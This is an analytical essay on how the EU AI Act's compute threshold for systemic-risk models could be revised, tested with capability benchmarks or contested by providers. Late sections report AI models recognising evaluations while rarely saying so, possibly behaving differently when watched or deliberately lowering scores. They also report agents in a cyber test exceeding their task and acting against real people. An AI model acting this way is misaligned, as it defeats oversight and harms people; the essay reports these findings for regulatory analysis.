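In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice, the independent experts who led its drafting as chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed the stricter duties would apply to a much smaller group of only 5 to 15 providers. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed but might soon cover far more than the most advanced models.

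They were counting providers, while the forecasts count models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers, so in mid-2025 the assumption still held. The difference affects how much work supervision takes. Under the code, a company writes one safety framework for all its models but must complete a full risk assessment before releasing each one, though it may reuse earlier work that still applies. It also reports to the AI Office on what it has done. If twelve companies release ten models each, the AI Office has twelve frameworks and up to 120 model assessments to read.

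It has few people to read them. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. If all 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 were on the EU market, each staff member would be responsible for about two. If the unit dealt only with the 15 or so new models near the frontier, it would have more than two people for each model.

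The chairs wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people, with 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They also recommended higher pay, faster recruitment and headhunting, as the British government's AI Security Institute had done. They complained that the AI Office's staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. Without staff assigned to this, the Commission would struggle to tell when the threshold needs changing.

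Erben and colleagues would let the regulator's capacity influence the threshold, because an authority that has to assess more models than it can handle will assess them badly. This is sensible administratively, but a shortage of staff at the Commission doesn't make a model less dangerous. Kumar and Manning mention the alternative of keeping the threshold, lightening the duties for less risky models and hiring more staff. The AI Office could also keep the duty to notify for every model above the threshold and spend most of its time on the newest and most capable ones.

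### The power to amend the threshold

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3) of the Commission's consolidated text, it "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The paragraph gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require this.

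Of the paragraph's two examples, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware, which lets more developers exceed it, is a reason to raise it. The paragraph gives no guidance for when both happen at once, as they have every year since the Act passed.

Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. They can block the act but not amend it. If neither objects, it takes effect. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time.

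This process is much faster than passing a law, but slow compared with the technology. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by half during a three-month objection period and more than doubles in six months. Drafting and consultation add to the delay, so the Commission has to choose a number that suits the following year's models rather than the ones that prompted the change.

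The words "shall adopt" express a duty, while "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when the duty applies. A government that wants a change can argue that the condition is already met, because the largest known training run used 50 times the threshold and 10^25 no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest. The Commission can answer that the threshold still covers the most advanced models, that efficiency gains are a reason not to raise it, and that providers of weaker models can contest the presumption. The Act sets no deadline, review interval or number of models at which the Commission must act, so it would be hard to prove that the Commission had neglected its duty.

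Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold, but does not mention removing compute as a criterion. The Commission's power to amend the threshold clearly allows it to replace 10^25 with another number. It is less certain whether it could replace the number with a formula. If the threshold moved automatically with the largest training run, Parliament and the Council could object to the formula but not to the numbers it later produced.

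Raising the threshold would save the AI Office work on harmless models. The most capable models below the new threshold would still belong to the stricter class, but their providers would no longer have to notify the Commission, so the Office would have to find these models itself and make the case for classifying them.

### Four rules applied to known training runs

The main proposals are to raise the threshold to 10^26, to tie it to the largest training run, to lower it as algorithms improve, and to add measures of capability. The table applies the present rule and the first three proposals to the largest known run of each year. No run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known for 2026, so the table uses Anthropic's statement for that year.

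| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | 10^25, unchanged | 10^26 | One tenth of the largest earlier run | 10^25 in 2023, divided by three each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Above (2.1 × 10^24) | Above (1.0 × 10^25) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Above (5.0 × 10^24) | Above (3.3 × 10^24) |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above (4.6 × 10^25) | Above (1.1 × 10^24) |
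| Most Claude models of 2026 | At most 10^26 | Probably above | Below | Uncertain (5 × 10^25) | Almost certainly above (3.7 × 10^23) |

The figures in brackets are the thresholds each rule would have produced. Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator determine the largest existing run every three months, so the relative rule uses the largest run as of the start of the quarter in which each model appeared.

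All of the rules would have covered Grok 4, so they differ mainly in how they treat models trained with less compute. Epoch AI's list includes numerical compute estimates for 25 models, all at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only two are above 10^26, and only six reach one tenth of Grok 3's compute.

#### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 in 2025 because they thought the existing threshold would include too many models, among them older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggested that the Commission review the threshold twice a year, looking at the number of models above it, the capabilities of recent models and new evidence on efficiency. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for a doubling. Elsewhere in the study, they leaned towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body,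 which would react faster but give developers less warning.

A fixed number gives developers the most certainty, because they can calculate their totals before buying any computing time and know that no competitor's decision will affect the result. Twice-yearly reviews reduce this certainty somewhat. Training runs last two to six months, and developers plan the infrastructure up to a year earlier, so the number could change several times between the first plan and the release. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator publish non-binding projections of future thresholds and avoid changing the threshold during a training run except in an emergency. The procedure for delegated acts also limits how quickly the number can be revised. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months, one revision would still be awaiting a decision when the next review began.

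Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also help only temporarily. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 grows from 7 to 24 during 2026, so it stays within the desired range of 10 to 20 for only part of that year.

Anthropic's disclosure is a more serious problem for the proposal. If most of the Claude models of 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at that level would have exempted Anthropic from notifying the Commission of them, although some were among the most capable models in the world. Later increases in the threshold would have made this problem worse. A threshold of 10^26 in mid-2025 that doubled every six months would have reached 4 × 10^26 a year later. The only models publicly known to exceed that level are Grok 4, by a clear margin, and Grok 3, only slightly.

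Erben and colleagues warned that efficiency might improve faster than compute grows, and that a regulator might then have to lower the threshold. In 2025 they thought compute was still growing faster, but they stressed that the measurements were uncertain. One company's statement makes raising the threshold tenfold look risky until the Commission has compared the compute of the leading models of 2026, though it does not prove that efficiency is improving faster.

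#### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold would adjust automatically as the largest models changed. The version in the table covers any model that used at least one tenth as much compute as the largest existing one. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to qualify, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third would cover 6 to 8, and lowering it to about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. The AI Office could choose a cutoff that suited its staffing and leave it unchanged for years.

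Developers would find it harder to plan. In the first quarter of 2025, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have set the threshold at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3 appeared that February, so the threshold for the second quarter would have been 4.6 × 10^25, about nine times as high. A company that released a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March would have had the full set of duties, but in April the same model would have been well below the threshold.

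The rule also gives a single company a lot of influence over the threshold. Without xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, the largest estimate would be Claude Opus 4's, and the threshold would be 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 5 × 10^25. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An inefficient training run can therefore raise the threshold for competitors that get the same capability from less compute. Erben and colleagues also worry that a leading company could manipulate the threshold by timing its disclosures.

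If companies keep their compute figures secret, a threshold based on the largest training run could reveal one of them. The AI Office may know the size of that run from notifications, but if it published a threshold at one tenth of it, anyone could multiply by ten and learn the company's figure. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general trend in leading models instead of a single run, which would help with both secrecy and outliers. The Commission could calculate the trend once a year and announce the new threshold in advance so that companies could plan for it.

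Another option is to set the threshold by rank. For its database, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. This always yields a manageable group, but it leaves companies with the same uncertainty as Hooker's percentile index.

Any relative threshold also needs a rule for older models. If a model's status depends on its rank at release, the number of covered models keeps growing, though slowly. If it depends on the current frontier, models drop out as larger ones appear, and their providers may stop assessing risks and reporting incidents while millions of people still use the models. Kumar and Manning observe that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the distance to the frontier.

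#### Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve

A regulator who wants to cover a fixed level of capability could divide the threshold each year by the estimated gain in efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026. It would almost certainly have covered the Claude models of 2026, along with a very large number of others. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above 10^23, more than half of which it did not consider notable.

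Many of these models would be old and comparatively weak. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could limit the rule to models developed after a certain date. But because of the complications, they regard a lower threshold as a last resort and would first use other legal means to deal with the spread of older capabilities.

In theory, the Commission could make this rule predictable by publishing a schedule of thresholds for the next five years. But published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to more than twentyfold a year, so the schedule would probably need correcting soon. A small company could plan a model below the threshold and then find, after a new study of efficiency led to a correction, that its next version needed a systemic-risk assessment.

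#### Adding measures of capability

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It could raise the compute threshold to keep the number of models manageable and use capability tests to find strong models trained with less compute. Of the four proposals, only this one deals with both larger training runs and better algorithms. Developers would have less certainty, however, because a model's capabilities can be tested only after it is trained. If the Commission raised the compute threshold before it had a working test, developers of efficient models would have no duty to notify it in the meantime.

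### The dispute over revision

France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Both governments had already opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023. France has a clear interest in the change because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption from two models made by the French company Mistral, which Epoch AI lists with estimates of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

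Yoshua Bengio and other experts also wanted the threshold revised, and they wanted providers to have a way to rebut the presumption. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter similarly listed a new threshold as one of several possible remedies, along with a quick and reliable procedure for contesting the presumption, criteria other than compute, and enforcement priorities limited to risks at the frontier. The chairs worried that the stricter class would lose its focus on the most advanced models, whereas the two governments were concerned about costs for domestic firms. A higher threshold frees the provider of every model below it, including any dangerous model, while a rebuttal frees only providers that can make a convincing case.

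In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on updating the threshold at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law, since it could change the threshold by delegated act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to act and tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

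The European Commission's text of 27 July 2026 still contained the 10^25 threshold, which was in force when the Commission's power to fine providers began six days later. One benefit of the delay is that the Commission avoided raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, when nobody outside the companies knew how little compute some of the leading models of 2026 would need.

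## Testing capabilities directly

The Commission could classify models by what they can do without a new law. Article 51(1)(a) already puts a model in the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the authorities may judge with "indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The Act names no benchmarks and sets no passing score.

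In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method for the Joint Research Centre. The method combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares it with the score of a reference model that the authority chooses. They left open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

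### Choosing the benchmarks

Each benchmark should be widely accepted (more than a hundred citations is a rough sign) and should measure either general ability or a skill that the other benchmarks miss. It should be public, so that providers can test their own models. It should also take little money and time to run. Hobbhahn and colleagues set the limit at about $1,000 in fees and three days of one skilled person's time.

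Finally, the benchmark must not be saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Under the proposal, the threshold is reached once the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

The proposed basket has six benchmarks. Four are question sets. MMLU-Pro covers academic knowledge, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert over half an hour, the hardest level of MATH covers mathematics, and HumanEval covers programming. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps. Agent tests are expensive, so providers would run only part of them, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

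### Combining the scores

Principal components analysis is a standard statistical method for finding what several measurements have in common. On a chart with one axis for each benchmark and one point for each model, the points form a long, narrow cloud, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction captures as much of the difference between models as a single number can. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this number as general capability.

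The calculation has three steps. The authority first works out the mean m and the standard deviation s, a measure of spread, of all models' scores on each benchmark. It then restates every score x as (x − m) / s, so that a difference on one benchmark is comparable with a difference on another. The analysis gives each benchmark a loading p, which reflects how closely its results move with the rest, and the combined score is

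score = sum over all benchmarks of p × (x − m) / s

Here is an example with invented scores for five models on two tests.

| Invented model | Knowledge test | Coding test | Knowledge, restated | Coding, restated | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 20% | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.12 |
| B | 55% | 40% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| C | 60% | 80% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| D | 65% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
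| E | 75% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The knowledge test has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the coding test has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. With only two positively related tests, the direction of greatest variation always lies halfway between the axes, so both loadings are 0.71. The combined score captures 82.5% of the variation between these models. The rest comes from differences such as C's unusual strength in coding.

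If the authority chooses D as the reference model, the line is at 0.35, and C, D and E have high-impact capabilities. Suppose a new model, F, scores 70% in knowledge and 45% in coding. Its combined score is 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × (−0.25) = 0.53, so F is above the line too. A point on the knowledge test counts twice as much as a point on the coding test, because the models' knowledge scores vary less.

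Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 real models and the first four benchmarks in their basket. They wrote each result as a fraction (0.70 for 70%) and multiplied it by a fixed factor: 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the hardest level of MATH and 1.98 for HumanEval. The combined score is the sum of the four products minus 5.25, and it captured 69% of the variation. Once restated, the four benchmarks had almost equal weight, from 23% to 26% each. The researchers therefore also offer a simpler version, a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights that the authority may set itself. The simpler version seems better for a legal rule, because companies and judges can follow it more easily and it would probably rank the models in much the same order.

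### Setting the line at a reference model

To illustrate the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference, with a score of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, only two models would have qualified. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the exact weights, and it is a policy decision. By July 2025, the researchers considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices.

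The method can classify models very differently from the compute threshold, as the following four models show.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 threshold | Combined score | Line at GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 (estimate) | Above | 0.99 | Reference model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | 0.52 | Below |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Below | 1.11 | Above |
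| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | 1.83 | Above |

The capability test identifies two efficient models that the compute threshold misses, and it exempts a larger but less capable one. Supporters of capability tests hope for this result, but the data are rough. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small and old model, is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics questions, slightly above o1-preview, but only 8% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers filled in a few missing results statistically, which may explain the 73% figure. They call the exercise a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

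They also checked how stable the ranking was, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one benchmark gave values of 0.91 to 0.93, and adding random errors of about five percentage points gave 0.91. The overall order is stable, but small changes in scores can still move models near a legal threshold across it. Mistral Large came tenth with a score of 0.94, just below GPT-4o. An extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it above the threshold.

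Most providers would not need to run every test. If a model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, its provider could stop there. The next step would set thresholds of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH. The researchers give these figures only as illustrations. In their data, 19 of the 33 models would have needed no testing beyond the first step, including R1, which was mismeasured.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to update the benchmarks, the threshold score and the test instructions every six months. The Commission can already use test results to judge a single model, but it would need a delegated act to make a score trigger notification. That procedure can take so long that a list of benchmarks written into the act could be out of date by the time it took effect. The Commission could put only the selection criteria in the act and publish the current list separately, but Parliament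 and the Council would then have no say over the list.

### Measuring generality by difficulty

A companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, is about the lower line, now mainly 10^23 FLOP, which separates general-purpose models from the rest. Burden and colleagues would test four broad abilities:

- attention and search
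- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

One objection to averaging benchmark scores is that benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many answers a guesser gets right. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly notes that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but that nobody can easily say by how much.

The annotated demand levels method rates each question by how much it demands of each ability. A puzzle might need little searching but a lot of reasoning. A language model assigns the ratings according to written rules, and human reviewers have checked its work. The existing collection has more than 16,000 rated questions. To test reasoning at level 3, an evaluator takes the questions rated 3 for reasoning and discards any rated above 3 for another ability, so that a failure probably reflects weak reasoning. The tested model's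 ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Burden and colleagues would also tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in ten can solve a level 1 question and one in a thousand can solve a level 3 question. At level 5, the authority would need to test about 100,000 people to find one who succeeds, so it would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

The authority could then average a model's scores across the four abilities, or require a minimum level in, say, three of them. On average, GPT-3.5 scored 2.30, Llama 3.1 405B 3.73, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. A threshold of 4.0 would exclude GPT-4o, although the study presents it as sensible and as capturing such models. It would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which is general-purpose by any ordinary reading of the Act, so it looks too high for this purpose.

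The same scale might be more useful for finding high-impact capabilities. For instance, it reflects the effects of distillation. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.68, almost as high as Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than fifty times as many parameters. Once models master the existing questions, evaluators can also add harder ones, rate them by the same rules, and still compare new results with old ones. This is the best available answer to saturation, provided the ratings remain reliable for questions that hardly any human can solve.

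### Safety tests as a second trigger

General ability is only a rough guide to danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Centre's studies, argues that a model with middling general scores may still help with a cyberattack, while a very capable one need not be dangerous. Vanschoren therefore proposes a double trigger that combines a capability test with safety tests.

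First, every general-purpose model would take a set of cheap capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below the capability threshold and showed no warning signs would usually need no further testing. Models above the threshold would then take expensive tests for specific dangers, as would models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general ability.

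| Risk | Example of what the tests measure | State of the tests in 2025, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Whether a model can carry out attacks on its own | Quite mature |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether a model, even without its safeguards, helps someone develop a weapon | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether one AI can persuade another to hand over money | Early |
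| Loss of control | How long a task an agent can complete alone | Early |

This division of labour makes sense because good safety tests need specialists, such as biologists for the weapons tests. But it does not fit the Act perfectly. Under Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the stricter class. Good safety results could not keep such a model out, except perhaps as evidence in a rebuttal. A model with modest general ability and one dangerous skill would probably need an individual designation. The second trigger could therefore help the Commission add models to the class or decide which to examine first, but it could not exempt the most capable ones.

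Testing for dangerous capabilities can also be dangerous. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task in a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Any decision on a model's legal status that depended on one of the paused tests would have had to wait.

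### Tests that wear out

In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated and that HumanEval might already be saturated. In February 2026, four months after the Commission presented their study, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

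The one-point rule for saturation might not catch such faults. If a benchmark marks some correct answers as wrong, even a perfect model will score well below 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling for such a benchmark, but someone would first have to find the faulty questions.

Questions leak partly because the method requires them to be public so that providers can test themselves, and public questions easily end up in training data. A model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is, so leaks would mostly bring harmless models into the class. The authority could keep some questions secret and run those tests itself, as the researchers suggest, but this would add to the work of a small AI Office.

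METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks of very different lengths so that its scale has no fixed maximum. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for a task that a model has an even chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

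Even this scale was running short of hard tasks in January, when METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the current rate of doubling, models would take about a year to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top.

Even when tests use longer tasks, their results may not carry over to ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement, and that its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work at OpenAI and Google, using tasks completed 80% of the time. The benchmark estimates were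 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Such a gap would be a serious problem for a threshold set at a fixed level of danger, but it matters less under the Act, which compares models with each other. If a test exaggerates every model's ability equally, their ranking stays the same. Much of any systematic error in METR's human completion times would also cancel out, because it would shift the reference model too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that such an error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress.

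### Tools, computing budgets and timing

A model's score also depends on how much computation and which tools it may use. R1 scored poorly because its tokens were limited, not because it lacked ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the authority to prescribe the test conditions in detail, and for agents they suggest a command line, a Python tool and a file-editing tool. They do not ask for the best possible set-up, because the method only needs to show differences between models. Burden and colleagues also want every model to have the same tools, fixed in advance.

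Identical conditions make the test fairer, but R1 shows that they can still produce the wrong ranking when one model needs to reason at greater length than another. The authority could test each model with several reasoning budgets and use its best result. This would cost more, and the highest budget would still be far below what a determined user might spend on a single important task.

Another drawback is that test results come only after training, perhaps shortly before release. This delay has become a bigger problem. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Developers could test unfinished versions, but they cannot reliably predict the final scores before training. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that predicting capabilities from scaling laws is "still elusive".

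This limits how far the Commission can satisfy critics such as Cohere and Meyers et al., who want regulators to rely less on compute. They have a good case on the final classification, which would no longer miss capable models trained with little compute and could drop weaker ones trained with a lot. But the Commission would still need compute, or some other figure that developers know in advance, for early notification and for security during training.

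### Models that recognise tests

Many models can now tell when someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an evaluator who looked only for openly stated suspicion would miss most cases. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

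Apollo Research (2026), which Hobbhahn co-founded, warns that this awareness makes evaluations less reliable as evidence, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The warning applies most strongly to the safety half of Vanschoren's double trigger. Recognising a test does not help a model answer a chemistry question it does not understand, so a high capability score remains good evidence of ability. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because the developer or the model can lower it on purpose.

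Vanschoren wants fixed safety benchmarks to be supplemented by experts who attack models in changing ways and authorities who keep monitoring the models after release. Monitoring would let the AI Office compare a model's behaviour in real use with its test results, but only once people were already using the model.

### Noticing when a test no longer separates models

An authority that uses benchmarks needs to know when one no longer distinguishes between models. The one-point rule helps, but the authority should also watch for scores that level off below the maximum. If several new models score about the same on an old test but differ clearly on a newer, harder one, scores on the old test have probably gone as high as they can.

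Statistics for the whole set of models can hide this. A table full of old, weak models will still show a strong first component, because the test easily separates the weak from the strong. The authority should repeat the analysis on only the ten or so models nearest the line. It should also rerun the reference model in each round, since a change in its score would show that the test conditions had changed.

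Having too few questions of the right difficulty is another warning sign. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes raised a model's horizon considerably. The proposed 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness. If two models each solve about 60% of tasks on average, their scores would differ by chance by up to 19 percentage points in 95% of comparisons if the results were independent, and by somewhat less when both attempt the same tasks. When the uncertainty is larger than the distance between a model's score and the threshold, the authority should add questions or treat the result as undecided.

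Evaluators can also check whether the questions that should be harder are harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) does this for 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a much smaller improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian recommends publishing plots of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons. If the AI Office did so for its own tests, providers could see whether the legal threshold fell in a range where a higher score meant a more capable model.

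## Hearing objections and designating models case by case

Capability tests can show that a model above the compute threshold is mediocre, or that one below it is among the best, but such a result changes a model's legal position only if someone acts on it. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can object to the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

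### Objecting to the presumption

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and the provider may submit them with its notification, according to *CHAPTER V*, an edition of the rules by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

The European Commission describes two ways to make this case. A provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, so it lacks the high-impact capabilities that systemic risks require. Or it can accept that the model has those capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines give no example of such a model, and it is hard to think of one, so most objections will probably be about capability.

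The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit the model's benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe other factors that affect capability, such as the model's design, data, training techniques, expected tools and the length of text it can handle. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one whose model used 5 × 10^25 and got the same scores.

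A provider cannot support its objection by pointing to safeguards, whether in place or planned. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can use the same safeguards to fulfil its duties under Article 55. This seems right, because users can find ways around safeguards. If safeguards took a model out of the systemic-risk class, its provider would no longer have to check that they still worked.

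Before rejecting an objection, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, hears its reply and gives it access to the file. The final decision must state reasons. Until the Commission decides, the provider has all the duties of the stricter class. If the Commission rejects the objection, those duties have applied since the model first met the condition. If it accepts the objection, they end on the day it informs the provider. This rule prevents providers from postponing safety work by filing weak objections. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a provider that objects in January and wins in July has spent six months on duties that it should not have had.

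A provider whose objection succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much more capable. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

A provider that notifies the Commission before training starts can support an objection only with unreliable forecasts, and Article 52 provides no express way to object later. A model that was among the best when its provider notified the Commission in 2025 may be far behind by 2028, but the Act's right to request reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated. The Commission could still consider a request from such a provider, and it should, because it says itself that the standard for high-impact capabilities rises over time.

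### How the General Court read similar words

The Commission judges an objection to the presumption of high-impact capabilities by whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" that presumption. This wording is not in Article 52 but matches the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that restricts the conduct of "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The DMA also uses numbers to presume that a company is a gatekeeper and lets the company object.

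ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tested those rules before the General Court of the European Union, which hears challenges to Commission decisions. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the court recorded that TikTok had 125 million users in the Union in 2022, well above the DMA's threshold of 45 million. ByteDance accepted the figures but denied that they made it a gatekeeper. It argued that its market value came mainly from China and that its turnover in the Union was low. It also pointed out that many TikTok users were active on rival networks.

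The Commission had rejected these arguments without opening a market investigation, the longer inquiry that the DMA provides for serious objections. ByteDance said that doubts or prima facie evidence should be enough to require one. The Court disagreed, holding that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard. A company must therefore show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, though it does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively. The Court also held that a company may use arguments without figures if they relate directly to the presumption.

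ByteDance lost, although the Court found that the Commission had wrongly called the company's low European turnover irrelevant, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains. But ByteDance had produced no evidence that it could not use its wealth from China to strengthen its position in Europe. The Court also refused to consider arguments and evidence that ByteDance had not first given to the Commission. AI providers should therefore include all their arguments and evidence in the notification, even if they expect to go to court.

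ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Biondi kept the plausibility standard and said a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" to meet it. But if they are, the Commission must open an investigation. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the judges.

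The AI Act may not require the same standard. The General Court relied on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 contains only the first. According to Schrepel, Biondi described the General Court's use of "exceptionally" as "unfortunate". If the high standard rests mainly on "manifestly", an AI provider could argue that the Commission has borrowed a test that legislators left out of the AI Act. The Commission could reply that Article 52(3) requires the provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risks, which sounds at least as demanding.

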